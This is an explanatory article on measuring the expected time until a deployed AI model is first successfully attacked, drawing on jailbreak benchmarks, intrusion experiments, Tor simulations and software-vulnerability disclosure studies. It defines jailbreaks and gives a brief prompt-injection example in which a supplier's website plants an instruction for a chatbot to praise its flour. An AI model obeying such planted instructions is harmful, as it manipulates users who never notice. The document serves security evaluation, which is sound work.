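# Expected time to first successful attack as a security measure for deployed AI models

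## Fixed test scores, time to first success and the terms they use

The expected time to first successful attack is how long a deployed system lasts, on average, before someone breaks its security. Researchers timed intruders on computer networks in the 1990s and later applied the idea to anonymity systems. The measure is still rarely used for large language models. Most testers run a fixed set of attacks against a model and report the share that succeeds. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), for example, researchers gave seven models the same prompts in the same order, collected one response to each prompt, and divided the number of successful attacks by the number of prompts.

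A 2% failure rate on a test like that one does not by itself show how long a model will be in public use before an attack first succeeds. That time also depends on how many people try, how skilled they are, and how often they try again after a refusal, none of which the score measures. According to the international report, as described in CADE's news article *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world.

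### The vocabulary of attacks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use of a model. For example, a bakery that wants to keep its recipes secret might train its website chatbot to refuse recipe requests, screen every reply with a classifier (a second program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden), and keep a log so that staff can block a customer who keeps trying.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. If a customer words a question so that the chatbot reveals the recipe for the rye loaf, that wording is a jailbreak. It is a universal jailbreak if the same wording also works for the brioche and most of the other recipes in the book. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes universal jailbreaks from cases where a model says something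 toxic once. His team is concerned with methods that repeatedly yield accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges that a harmful project would take.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads that make it act against its user or operator. For example, the bakery's chatbot might look up flour prices on suppliers' websites, and one supplier might have added an instruction for AI systems to praise its flour. The customer who asked about prices did nothing wrong and may never notice the manipulation.

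The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed in a test. If the baker asks for fifty recipes, once each, and gets one, the ASR is 2%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published rates count goals, and that researchers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. They re-examined one comparison in which a method with an ASR of 89% appeared to be better than another with 31%. The first method was allowed 392 responses to each request, and the second was allowed one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better. They liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

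The measured success rate also depends on how replies are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one family of attacks in two ways. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the models, many of the successes under the first method only translated the request back into English.

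An attacker model describes who attacks, with what skill, access, resources and aim, and how often. The bakery's model might describe two hundred curious customers a day who have no technical training, use only the chat window and give up after ten minutes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Chouldechova and her co-authors ask for something similar before anyone compares two success rates: a definition of success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. An estimate in days also requires the frequency of attacks.

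### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Decades ago, researchers working on translation and document search faced the gap between a system's test scores and its performance in use. *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (Galliers and Spärck Jones, 1993) reviewed the field's evaluation methods and concluded that they needed much more development, particularly to take account of a system's tasks and settings. The book that followed distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic criteria, in a passage reproduced in the workshop report *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, and the field still uses the distinction. Intrinsic criteria relate to a system's own objective, while extrinsic criteria relate to its role in the setting where people use it. For a translation program, the quality of the translation is an intrinsic criterion, and how easily human editors can correct the output is an extrinsic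 one.

Whether a criterion is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what counts as the system under test. If the system includes both the program and its editors, the speed at which they produce a finished text becomes an intrinsic criterion, and the text's usefulness to its reader is the extrinsic one. Similarly, a language model can be tested alone or together with the classifiers and account monitoring around it. Here an intrinsic measure is a score obtained by testing the model itself under fixed conditions. An extrinsic measure describes what happens to the model in use, such as the time until somebody first attacks it successfully.

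A better score on an intrinsic test, which measures how well a system does its own task, does not always bring a better result on an extrinsic test, which measures how well the system serves its purpose. Spärck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, gives the example of speech recognition, where researchers competed to lower the word error rate, the share of words a program transcribes wrongly. Many of those errors do not matter to somebody searching an archive of recordings, since search indexes usually drop small grammatical words anyway. Once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method affects the result far more than the transcription does. She advised, "Don't look at the system, look at its role". She had already argued in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (1994) that intrinsic tests are of limited value for general-purpose systems, which need extrinsic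 testing in a variety of environments. Her argument applies to public language models, which are among the most general-purpose software.

Security poses a difficulty that translation doesn't, because attackers are trying to make the system fail and they learn. Mansourzadeh and Somayaji (2024), in *Towards Foundational Security Metrics*, argue that a configuration can be fairly secure today and hopelessly insecure tomorrow without any change to the system. Their example is a defence that shuffles the layout of a program's memory, which at first stopped virtually all attempts to exploit a common class of software flaw. Attackers then developed more complicated methods, and the defence now gives much less protection, though it would still score as well as before on a fixed set of old attacks.

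Intrinsic tests cost little to run, are repeatable, and let a developer change one safeguard and see the effect before release. Extrinsic evaluation is harder to carry out. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, describe the usual way to evaluate a component, which is to run the whole application with and without it and compare the results. This doesn't work for a deployed model, because nobody can release the same model to the same public twice, once with a safeguard and once without. The time to first success also becomes known only after the damage is done, so a developer would want to estimate it in advance.

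### Time to first success

Let T be the time from a stated start, such as the hour of release, until the first attack that meets a stated definition of success. T is a random variable because it depends on who happens to try which attack, and when. We can describe T with three quantities from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until death or failure.

The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that no attack has succeeded by time t. If S(30 days) = 0.6, there is a 60% chance that no attack succeeds in the first 30 days. The expected time to first success, E[T], is the area under the curve of S(t).

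The hazard is the rate of first success at a given moment, given that no attack has succeeded before. When time is counted in attempts, it is the probability that attempt k succeeds if all earlier ones failed. A rising hazard is consistent with attackers learning, and a sudden drop with the developer having just fixed a weakness.

A censored observation is a trial that ended before any success, so only a lower bound on T is known. Censoring is common because testers' budgets run out and contests close. Suppose ten testers each get ten hours with a model. Four break it, after 1, 2, 4 and 5 hours, and six fail. The average over the four successes is 3 hours. Counting the six failures as successes at the tenth hour gives an average of 7.2 hours. Both averages are biased downwards. If the hazard is constant, the standard estimate is the total testing time divided by the number of successes, which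 is 72/4 = 18 hours.

That is the expected time for one tester working alone. Many people can attack a released model at once, so the time that matters is how long it takes until any one of them succeeds. With ten such testers working in parallel, the expected time falls to 1.8 hours.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply these methods to language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Because a plain success rate ignores the effort an attack took, they count how many attack strategies an automated attacker tries before one works. They assign infinity to a run that reaches its limit without success. To compare models without guessing what would happen beyond the limit, they add up the probabilities that a jailbreak has occurred by the first strategy, by the second, and so on up to the limit. A larger sum means earlier jailbreaks, even when two models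 end with the same success rate.

The measure is older than language models. According to *Age-Dependent Differential Privacy* (2022), Wright and colleagues proposed the time until an adversary's success as a privacy metric. It now has an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, with wording that closely follows an earlier survey, *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015). The entry calls the metric "pessimistic" because it assumes the adversary eventually succeeds, and warns that the result depends on how success is defined. For Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through several relays, success could mean that the adversary controls every relay on a user's path. The OECD's disclaimer states that a listing in the catalogue is not an endorsement.

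The pessimistic assumption that an attack will eventually succeed is also needed mathematically, because E[T] is infinite if there is any chance that nobody ever succeeds. In that case, one has to use a median or a sum up to a limit, like the one Talokar and her co-authors use. The assumption looks reasonable for present language models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

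### The simplest case: a constant rate

Suppose attempts arrive at an average rate r, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The first success comes at attempt k if k − 1 attempts fail and the next one works, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1) · p. The average of k under this distribution is 1/p. Attempts arrive 1/r apart on average, so

E[T] = 1/(rp).

If the attempts also arrive at random moments, the hazard is constant at rp and the survival function is S(t) = e^(−rpt).

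If each attempt has a probability p = 1 in 10,000 of succeeding and attackers make 2,000 attempts a day, the expected time to first success is 10,000/2,000 = 5 days. The actual time varies widely. The first success has an 18% chance of coming on the first day, a 50% chance of coming within about three and a half days, and a 5% chance of taking more than fifteen days. If attempts double to 4,000 a day, the expected time drops to 2.5 days, although the model is unchanged and would get the same score on any fixed test. If the developer also halves p, the expected time returns to 5 days.

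The model that failed 2% of its test does not necessarily have a 2% chance of failing on every attempt the public makes. If it did, the first successful attack would take 50 attempts on average, or 36 minutes at 2,000 attempts a day. But the score could equally mean that one request in fifty always works and the other forty-nine never do.

### Four clocks

Researchers measure T in calendar time, attacker hours, attempts or money. In the example above, the expected number of attempts is 10,000, which takes 5 days at 2,000 attempts a day. A person typing each attempt by hand would need about 333 hours at two minutes per attempt. If a program sends them at two cents each, they cost 200 dollars.

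These conversions hold only while the rates behind them stay the same, and a change can affect one measure without affecting another. A cap on messages per account may lengthen the calendar time without changing the number of attempts. A fall in the price of computing makes the attack cheaper but doesn't shorten it. Attempts are not a uniform unit either. Nguyen and colleagues note that two attacks that collect the same number of responses can differ greatly in the computing needed to prepare them.

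AISI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in attacker hours. For certain kinds of malicious request, its testers found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. To convert those hours into days of public deployment, one would need to know how many people with that skill are trying to jailbreak the model and how many hours a day they spend on it.

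### What the formula assumes

The formula 1/(rp) requires r and p to stay constant. A burst of publicity raises r, and p changes whenever attackers learn something or the developer fixes something. Under a constant hazard, a model that has gone a month without a successful attack has the same expected time remaining until one as it had on its first day, which is hard to believe of a system that people are actively studying.

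It also requires attempts to be independent. Nguyen and colleagues give the matching formula for the probability of success within K attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. They caution that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks, where each attempt builds on the last, or for requests of different difficulty.

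Finally, measuring T requires someone to observe the first success. If an attacker succeeds without reporting it, the true T ends then, but the public count continues until someone else succeeds and reports it. A false or exaggerated claim stops the public count too early, unless someone checks the claim against the stated definition of success.

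## Timing intruders under known conditions: the Chalmers experiment and Tor

Reliability engineers describe a machine by how it behaves in use, for example by the average time until it fails. In the early 1990s computer security had no equivalent measure. The Orange Book, a US Department of Defense standard, graded systems by their safeguards and by how their developers had built them. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) pointed out that a system with a higher grade might be no harder to break into.

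### Effort in place of time

They proposed to borrow the engineers' method. A security breach would correspond to a failure, a vulnerability to a fault, and the population of attackers to ordinary working conditions. Finding a counterpart for operating time was harder. A computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, but that is no evidence that it would resist an attack. An attacker can also practise on a different machine, so much of her work doesn't involve the target. If she bribes an employee, her chance of success depends on the size of the bribe and hardly at all on how long the bribery takes.

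Littlewood and his co-authors therefore replaced time with effort, a quantity meant to combine the attacker's working time, money, experience and ability. If E is the effort that attackers spend before the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. This is the survival function S(t) with effort in place of time, and the mean of E is the expected effort to breach.

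The owner of a system still wants an answer in months or years. Getting one requires finding out first how breaches depend on effort, and then how much effort attackers spend per day. The paper deals only with the first step, on the grounds that the second depends too much on circumstances and that resistance to a given effort is more naturally treated as a property of the system. In the formula 1/(rp), p comes from the first step and r from the second. The expert hours that testers report for language models also belong to the first step.

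### The doubts of its authors

Littlewood and colleagues called their work tentative and raised most of the objections to it themselves. They asked, for instance, whether the hazard would be constant. An attacker will probably try her best ideas first. Suppose she has three, each taking an hour to try, with success rates of 30%, 10% and 2%. The hazard then falls each hour, so a system that has survived two hours is less likely to be breached in the next hour than it was in the first. If she learns from her failures, however, the hazard rises. The two effects might cancel out and leave the hazard roughly constant, which would make the time between breaches roughly exponentially distributed, but nobody had the data to tell.

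They also asked how to add up the efforts of several attackers. If the attackers are alike and independent, and succeed at random, only their total effort matters, and the probability that the system survives is e^(−λ(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)), where λ is the rate of breaches per unit of effort. A thousand people who spend an hour each are then as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. The researchers doubted that attackers are independent, because attackers may learn from each other and may choose from the same small set of ideas. If a thousand people all try the same obvious trick and it fails, the owner learns much less than from a thousand hours of varied attacks.

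Security also differs from reliability in that an engineer can in principle list every input a program might receive, while an attacker may invent something that neither she nor the system's owner had imagined before. It's also possible that no amount of effort would produce a breach. Because the method relies on counting breaches, the authors recommended starting with systems of modest security. They suggested controlled experiments with "tame" attackers, and some of the authors were already running one.

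### Students against a university network

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes this pilot experiment, which the researchers believed to be the first of its kind. It took place at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg in February and March 1993. The target was a network of 22 workstations and a shared file server, which other people kept using for their ordinary work. The researchers planted no weaknesses in the network. The attackers were students chosen for their interest in computers, most of them in the final years of a computer engineering degree. Each had an ordinary user account and physical access to the workstations but not to the server. The rules forbade them to work together or seriously disrupt the system.

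Before the experiment, each student filled in a form about their previous experience. The students had to report every breach and every attack, including the time and resources each attack took, but they did not report some of their activity. The network also logged their commands, more than 73,000 in all. The researchers set no end date at first, because a deadline might have changed how the students spread their effort. After about five weeks hardly anyone was still attacking, so the researchers announced that the experiment would end three weeks later.

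Twenty-two students came to the first briefing and 13 took part. Over the seven weeks they sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. About two thirds of the methods were standard ones, which the students generally knew already or could carry out with existing software. All nine students who tried the most common method succeeded, and seven of them went on to gain control of the whole system. Some then lost interest, disappointed that it was so easy.

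The system's administrator knew about the experiment but noticed very little. He took only one action that was definitely a response to an attacker. Timing the first breach from his observations alone could have given a far longer time than the true one.

Olovsson and colleagues warned that the totals mean little on their own, because the students had different ideas of what counted as a breach. Some reported a two-stage intrusion as one breach and others as two. Some did not report a partial success as a breach, although they described it elsewhere as something they had gained.

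Effort was even harder to record. Many students left out the time they had spent thinking and planning. Some ran software on many machines at once, and it wasn't clear how to add machine time to a person's working time. Others used programs that somebody else had written, so their hours understated the work behind the attack. Even with the most common method, one student had to look up the details in manuals and so took much longer than most of the others. The researchers had set out to find a single number for effort, but they did not find one in the pilot.

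### Three phases of an attack

Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, again invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded their activities continuously. From these further experiments, they hypothesized that an attacker's chance of success changes over three phases. In the learning phase, a breach is unlikely, and if one occurs it is mostly luck. The probability of success is considerably higher in the standard attack phase, then drops again in the innovative phase, when the attacker has to come up with something new.

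*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) reports that breaches in the standard phase were statistically equivalent and that the times between them followed an exponential distribution. This is evidence, at least for that phase, of the constant hazard that Littlewood and his co-authors had been unsure about. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability modelling methods could be applicable.

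The average time between breaches in the standard phase differs from the time to the first breach. Suppose a beginner spends 20 hours learning and then breaks in every 5 hours on average. Her first breach comes after about 25 hours, so an estimate based on the standard phase alone would be five times too short. If a system's owner has closed off all the standard methods, the first breach has to come from the innovative phase, where success is rarer and the exponential result does not apply. A developer who has blocked every published jailbreak is in a similar position.

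Students are a reasonable substitute for capable amateurs who already have an account, such as curious employees or the first users to test the limits of a new public service. The pilot's organisers wanted ordinary users and no professional attackers. Their students differed enough in knowledge and ability to show that even a fairly uniform group doesn't have a single time to breach.

The students are a poor substitute for attackers with something to gain. They could not profit from the data on the system, were not allowed to damage it and had nothing to fear from detection. Most of those who gave an opinion said their own interest drove them and the prize made no difference. Most would also have preferred to work in small groups, which they thought was more realistic. A criminal group can divide up the work and has a reason to continue after the easy methods fail, so scaling up the students'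 times is not enough to predict how long a system would withstand one.

Recruiting attackers is expensive. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen et al., 2006) avoids this by calculating the expected time from the number of known vulnerabilities in a system and an assumed level of attacker skill. An owner can then compare the system before and after a repair without waiting for an attack. But many of the inputs are guesses, such as how many working attack tools an expert or a beginner has and how long each stage of the work takes. Because the result is given in days, it looks like a measurement even when nobody has observed an attacker of the kind described.

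### Tor

For the anonymity network Tor, the most important inputs are available. Tor sends each connection through three relays, most of which volunteers run. The first relay, called the guard, can see who the user is, and the last, called the exit, can see which site the user is visiting. Anyone who runs both relays on the same path can link the user to the site by matching the patterns of traffic going in and coming out. Tor's software chooses relays at random, favouring those with more bandwidth. At the time of the study, it kept each guard for 30 to 60 days but chose the exit again for every new path.

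In *Users Get Routed* (2013), Johnson, Wacek and colleagues computed how long a Tor user could expect to go before one adversary controlled both ends of a path. They argued that earlier measures described the network at a single moment, or all of its traffic together, and so didn't show how safe a user's particular habits were over time.

The researchers' main adversary adds relays with a total bandwidth of 100 MiB (about 105 million bytes) per second, roughly what some volunteer groups already contributed. They tested five ways of dividing this bandwidth and chose the one with the best chance of at least one success, which gave five sixths to a guard relay and one sixth to an exit relay.

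The researchers also modeled the users. The "typical" user reads email, chats, edits documents, visits Facebook and searches the web at fixed hours every day, making 2,632 connections a week. Other models represent someone who uses only a chat service during working hours, and someone who shares files on weekend nights. The researchers admitted that these models were somewhat artificial. They then replayed the six months from October 2012, using Tor's archived records of which relays were running, and simulated each case at least 50,000 times, enough to make a sampling error of more than one percentage point very unlikely.

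For every type of user, the adversary had a better than 80% chance of success within six months, and the median time was less than 70 days. Most of the delay came from the guard, since the median time until a user picked the adversary's guard was 50 to 60 days, compared with less than 2.5 days for the exit. Doubling the bandwidth roughly halved the time to first success, which is consistent with the formula 1/(rp) if p doubles. The adversary had a 50% chance of succeeding within 30 days with 200 MiB per second, but a less than 10% chance over the whole period with 10 MiB per second.

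However, the formula greatly underestimates the time to first compromise if one applies it to single connections. The median share of connections that the adversary compromised was between 0.25% and 1.5%, depending on the type of user. If each connection had an independent 0.25% chance, the first success would take 400 connections on average, or about one day of typical use. The simulated median time was more than 50 days. A user's connections are not independent because they share guards. A user with safe guards stays safe for weeks, while one who picks the adversary's guard is soon compromised several times.

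The results also depend on the attacker. Johnson and colleagues considered a second adversary who operates one of the networks that carry Tor's traffic but runs no relays. For users in the most exposed of five locations, this adversary succeeded within three months in over 98% of simulations. In the least exposed location, more than half of typical users escaped for all three months. If the adversary controlled two networks, the median time for a typical user fell from over three months to one day. The file sharer did worse than the typical user against the adversary with relays, but slightly better against the operator of a single network in the least exposed location.

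Johnson and his co-authors could calculate these times because they studied one known attack and defined success exactly, as the adversary holding both ends of a path. The main source of chance is Tor's procedure for choosing relays, which its designers had documented. At Chalmers, the students chose what to try, and the definition of a breach was in dispute. But the Tor researchers assumed that an adversary at both ends always matches the traffic correctly, only watches, and never adapts its strategy to what happens. They did not consider other attacks on Tor, any of which might succeed sooner.

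Within those limits, a simulation can rerun the same months with a different design, which a public release can't. The researchers tried this with a proposed version of Tor that avoids congested paths. This design shortened the time to first success only slightly but raised the share of compromised connections much more. Comparing the two designs by time to first success alone would have missed most of the damage.

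## Software releases and the time to their first known vulnerability

The Chalmers researchers recruited attackers, and the Tor researchers simulated them. Anyone can attack released software, just as anyone can attack a public AI model, and nobody counts the attempts. But people have been publishing software flaws for decades, so researchers can look up how long a release lasted before its first flaw became known.

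*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured the time from release to first known vulnerability for 38 popular software packages, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. The researchers established release dates for 700 versions and collected more than 30,000 vulnerabilities made public between January 1999 and January 2008. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. The researchers counted only vulnerabilities with a demonstrated practical exploit, and dated each one from the day a recognised source first made it public.

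The measured time to first known vulnerability ends with a public report, which is not the same as a successful attack. Attackers may have used the flaw for months before the report, or they may never use it.

### The honeymoon

Software engineers expect bug reports to come fastest just after a release. Users run into the obvious bugs first, developers fix them, and the remaining bugs are harder to find. If security flaws followed the same pattern, the hazard would fall over time, and the wait for the first flaw would usually be shorter than the wait for the second.

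Clark and colleagues found that in 431 of 700 releases (62%), the time from release to the first vulnerability was longer than the time from the first to the second. They called this a positive "honeymoon". The median honeymoon ratio, which is the first interval divided by the second, was 1.54 and rose to 1.8 for major releases. The median time to the first vulnerability was 110 days, with a range from one day to over three years.

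If people found flaws at random at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait for the second in half of releases, and the median ratio of the two waits would be 1. The results suggest that the rate of discovery rises after a release, though the rise doesn't appear in every year. The share of releases with a positive honeymoon was 71% in 2002, but 50% in 2001 and 49% in 2004, about what a constant rate would produce.

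Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The open-source and closed-source releases add up to 679, not 700, and the median ratio for the whole sample is higher than the median for either group (1.23 and 1.48). The researchers don't explain how they treated releases with fewer than two reported flaws, which are the censored observations in a study of this kind.

### Old code and familiar attackers

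New versions of a program usually contain a lot of old code. Of the first vulnerabilities, 77% also affected earlier versions and had gone unreported in them, even though one might expect years of use to make old code safer. These were evidently not the easy flaws engineers expect people to find first.

Clark and colleagues then compared first vulnerabilities in old code with those introduced in the new version. The median honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high for the new flaws. They concluded that attackers' familiarity with a system matters much more in this early period than the quality of its code. Reusing code shortens the honeymoon because attackers have already studied it.

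About 21% of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the affected version was released. Accounting for these cases reduced the median time to the first exploit from 110 to 83 days and the median ratio from 1.54 to 1.0, so the typical release no longer had a honeymoon.

Familiarity can also distort comparisons between products. People found 66 vulnerabilities in Windows Vista in its first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP, and Microsoft credited its new development process with the reduction. But XP had been on sale for six years by then, and people had found only 28 vulnerabilities in its first year.

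The evidence for familiarity is indirect, because the researchers did not measure what attackers knew or how hard they tried. They suggested that finding one flaw might teach attackers how to find similar ones or leave them with reusable tools. They also suggested that a first discovery might attract other attackers. A program also tends to gain users after its release, which makes it a more attractive target. In the formula 1/(rp), added attackers and users raise r by increasing the amount of attacking, while learning raises p. The dates of the reports alone aren't enough to tell these effects apart.

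Delays in publication could also produce an apparent honeymoon. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before they publish the details (Mosk 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). Suppose they find one flaw 20 days after a release and another on day 50, and wait 90 days each time. The public record then shows 110 days before the first flaw and only 30 more before the second, although the first flaw actually took 20 days to find and the second took another 30. If this custom was already common before 2008, it accounts for part of the effect.

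Familiarity probably isn't the only reason for the honeymoon. In the study, 62% of releases whose first vulnerability was in old code had a positive honeymoon, the same share as in the whole sample, even though attackers had had years to study that code. Familiarity does explain why the ratio is lower for old code than for new.

A long period without a known vulnerability is weak evidence that a system is secure. A language model that goes three months without a published jailbreak may resist attacks well, or attackers may still be learning how it behaves. If it was built much like its predecessor, attackers who know the older model need less time to learn the new one. To judge whether the model resists attacks or attackers are still learning it, the developer needs to know how much skilled effort they have already put into attacking it.

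### What happens when a flaw becomes public

The first public report can come long after the first attack. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured this delay using data from 11 million computers that ran software from the security company Symantec. They took malicious files that antivirus programs had linked to known vulnerabilities, then searched older download records for the same files. If a file had appeared before its vulnerability became public, they counted a zero-day attack, which is an attack that uses an undisclosed flaw.

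They found 18 such vulnerabilities, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and averaged 312 days. Fifteen of them reached fewer than 1,000 computers each, which helps explain why they went unnoticed. Some attacks may have begun before the download records did, so these durations are lower bounds. The method missed 24 zero-day vulnerabilities that Symantec's analysts already knew about, in some cases because the malicious file changed with each copy.

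After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras also found exploits in the field within 30 days for 42% of the vulnerabilities that attackers began to use only after disclosure. They inferred that criminals watch for new disclosures.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction, because the researchers counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards. Growing attacks may also partly cause disclosure, since a vendor often learns of a zero-day flaw when somebody detects an attack that uses it.

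People have long disagreed about whether to publish a flaw before a fix exists. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) estimated how the likelihood of attack changes with disclosure and with patches, the updates that fix a flaw. They point out that the better policy for society depends on these changes. According to Mosk's summary, they found that attacks rise in the short run both after disclosure and after the release of a patch. A patch can help attackers because they can study what it changed to work out the flaw, then attack computers whose owners have not installed it.

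*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure of flaws with more limited forms. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, and the risk of a first attack after the report was higher. A time to first success measured under one disclosure policy may therefore not apply under another.

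### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with twelve named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and IBM joined in May. The partners used the model to search their own software and open-source software for flaws. Mosk studied what happened when these firms suddenly began to publish many more of them.

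For each flaw, he compared the publication date with the date of the first public evidence that attackers had used it. He took this evidence from two catalogues, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the other from the security firm VulnCheck. He used the earliest of three dates: when CISA listed the flaw, when VulnCheck listed it, and when the first report of exploitation known to VulnCheck appeared. He classed the flaw as a zero-day if that date was on or before the publication date.

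For other flaws, he checked whether evidence appeared within 30, 60 or 90 days. He left out any flaw that had been public for less than the full period when his data ended on 28 October 2026. Without this rule, recent flaws would look safer only because attackers had had less time to use them.

Mosk gives the following figures for flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, before the programme's launch:

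| Firms whose products had the flaw | Flaws published | Share with evidence of exploitation by October 2026 | Share of exploited flaws already in use at publication | Median days from publication to first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing firms | 9,246 | 2.39% | 57% | 0 |
| 26 other large non-Chinese firms | 5,287 | 1.42% | 44% | 6 |
| Chinese firms | 3,906 | 1.61% | 25% | 175 |
| All other firms | 84,790 | 1.49% | 41% | 17 |

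The recorded time depends on who is watching for attacks as well as on what attackers do. Chinese firms had a median of 175 days, but this doesn't mean that their products resisted attack for longer. Most of their exploited flaws were in routers and cameras, and CISA, which concentrates on US government networks, listed only 6% of these flaws, compared with 72% for the Glasswing firms. Mosk concludes that people observe attacks on Chinese products later, not less often.

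After the launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of Chinese firms. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. But the firms still published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, with no detectable change from before the launch.

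The share is therefore lower mostly because more flaws were published. If a firm publishes 100 flaws one year and 250 the next, and attackers use two each year, the share falls from 2% to 0.8%. An attack success rate can fall in the same way when a tester adds requests that nobody outside the test would make.

These results do not necessarily contradict the huge increases in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras observed after disclosure, because those researchers looked at flaws that attackers were already using, while Mosk counted every published flaw, and around 98% of these have no known exploitation. Publicity may cause a rush of attacks on a useful flaw and have little effect on the rest. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, while the number that attackers used did not rise detectably. One would expect this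 if attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws.

### Confounded comparisons

Anthropic did not choose the Glasswing firms at random, so the study depends on finding similar firms without access. Chinese firms are useful for comparison because they could not obtain the model at any point, but they are smaller, and Chinese law restricts when and to whom researchers may disclose flaws. Exploitation of their products also takes longer to discover. In the main period of the study, Mosk found only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products that attackers exploited within three months, compared with 59 in the Glasswing firms' products.

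The 26 other large firms are more similar, and evidence of exploitation appears about as quickly for their products. But some of them may have gained access when the programme expanded on 2 June, so the comparison with them covers only the first two months after launch. The fall in the share of exploited flaws is statistically significant over one month but not three when compared with Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when compared with the large firms. Mosk describes the decline as "suggestive rather than established".

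The effect of Mythos Preview is also hard to separate from the effect of earlier AI models. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned firms from all its models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. When Mosk allows for a separate change at the Glasswing firms starting that month, the rise in disclosures that he attributes to Mythos Preview drops from about 120% to about 63%.

The zero-day share can also fall even if the number of zero-days stays the same. Vendors often discover a zero-day because somebody has detected an attack, whereas models that scan code mostly find flaws that nobody is using, and adding thousands of these flaws to the total lowers the share. The number of zero-days would have to fall to show that defenders had found flaws before attackers could use them, and so far it hasn't. Even a large fall would be hard to detect in six months, because the Glasswing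 firms have only about four zero-days a month and attackers had probably developed most of the recent ones before April.

The count of exploited flaws is also imprecise. It rules out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but not a smaller rise or fall. Mosk could not estimate how the time from disclosure to exploitation had changed, because attackers began exploiting only five of the newly published Glasswing flaws in the 90 days after disclosure.

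### Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

Companies can't fix every flaw at once, so they need to know which ones attackers are likely to use. Many rely on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how much damage it allows and how easy it is to exploit. CVSS is an intrinsic measure because it describes the flaw, not what attackers do with it.

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared these scores with Symantec's records of real attacks. The US national database contained 49,599 vulnerabilities, and Symantec had recorded attacks on 1,277 of them. Of the exploited vulnerabilities, 79% scored 6 or more (medium or high), but so did more than half of the unexploited ones. On these figures, a vulnerability with such a score had only about a 3.6% chance of having been exploited, compared with about 2.6%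 for all vulnerabilities.

Information about the attackers was far more useful. Criminals sell packages of ready-made attacks called exploit kits. Symantec had recorded attacks on 76% of the flaws in those kits, compared with 4% of the flaws that had published demonstration code but were not in a kit. Symantec's records mainly cover attacks on the general public, for which criminals use such kits, so the gap may be smaller for attacks on a particular company.

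FIRST, an international association of computer security teams, publishes a daily Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) score for every catalogued flaw. The score is the predicted probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. According to Mosk, EPSS estimates this probability from exploitation that security firms have observed and from features of the flaw. The Glasswing firms' flaws from the six months before the launch had an average score of 0.16% at the end of the month after publication.

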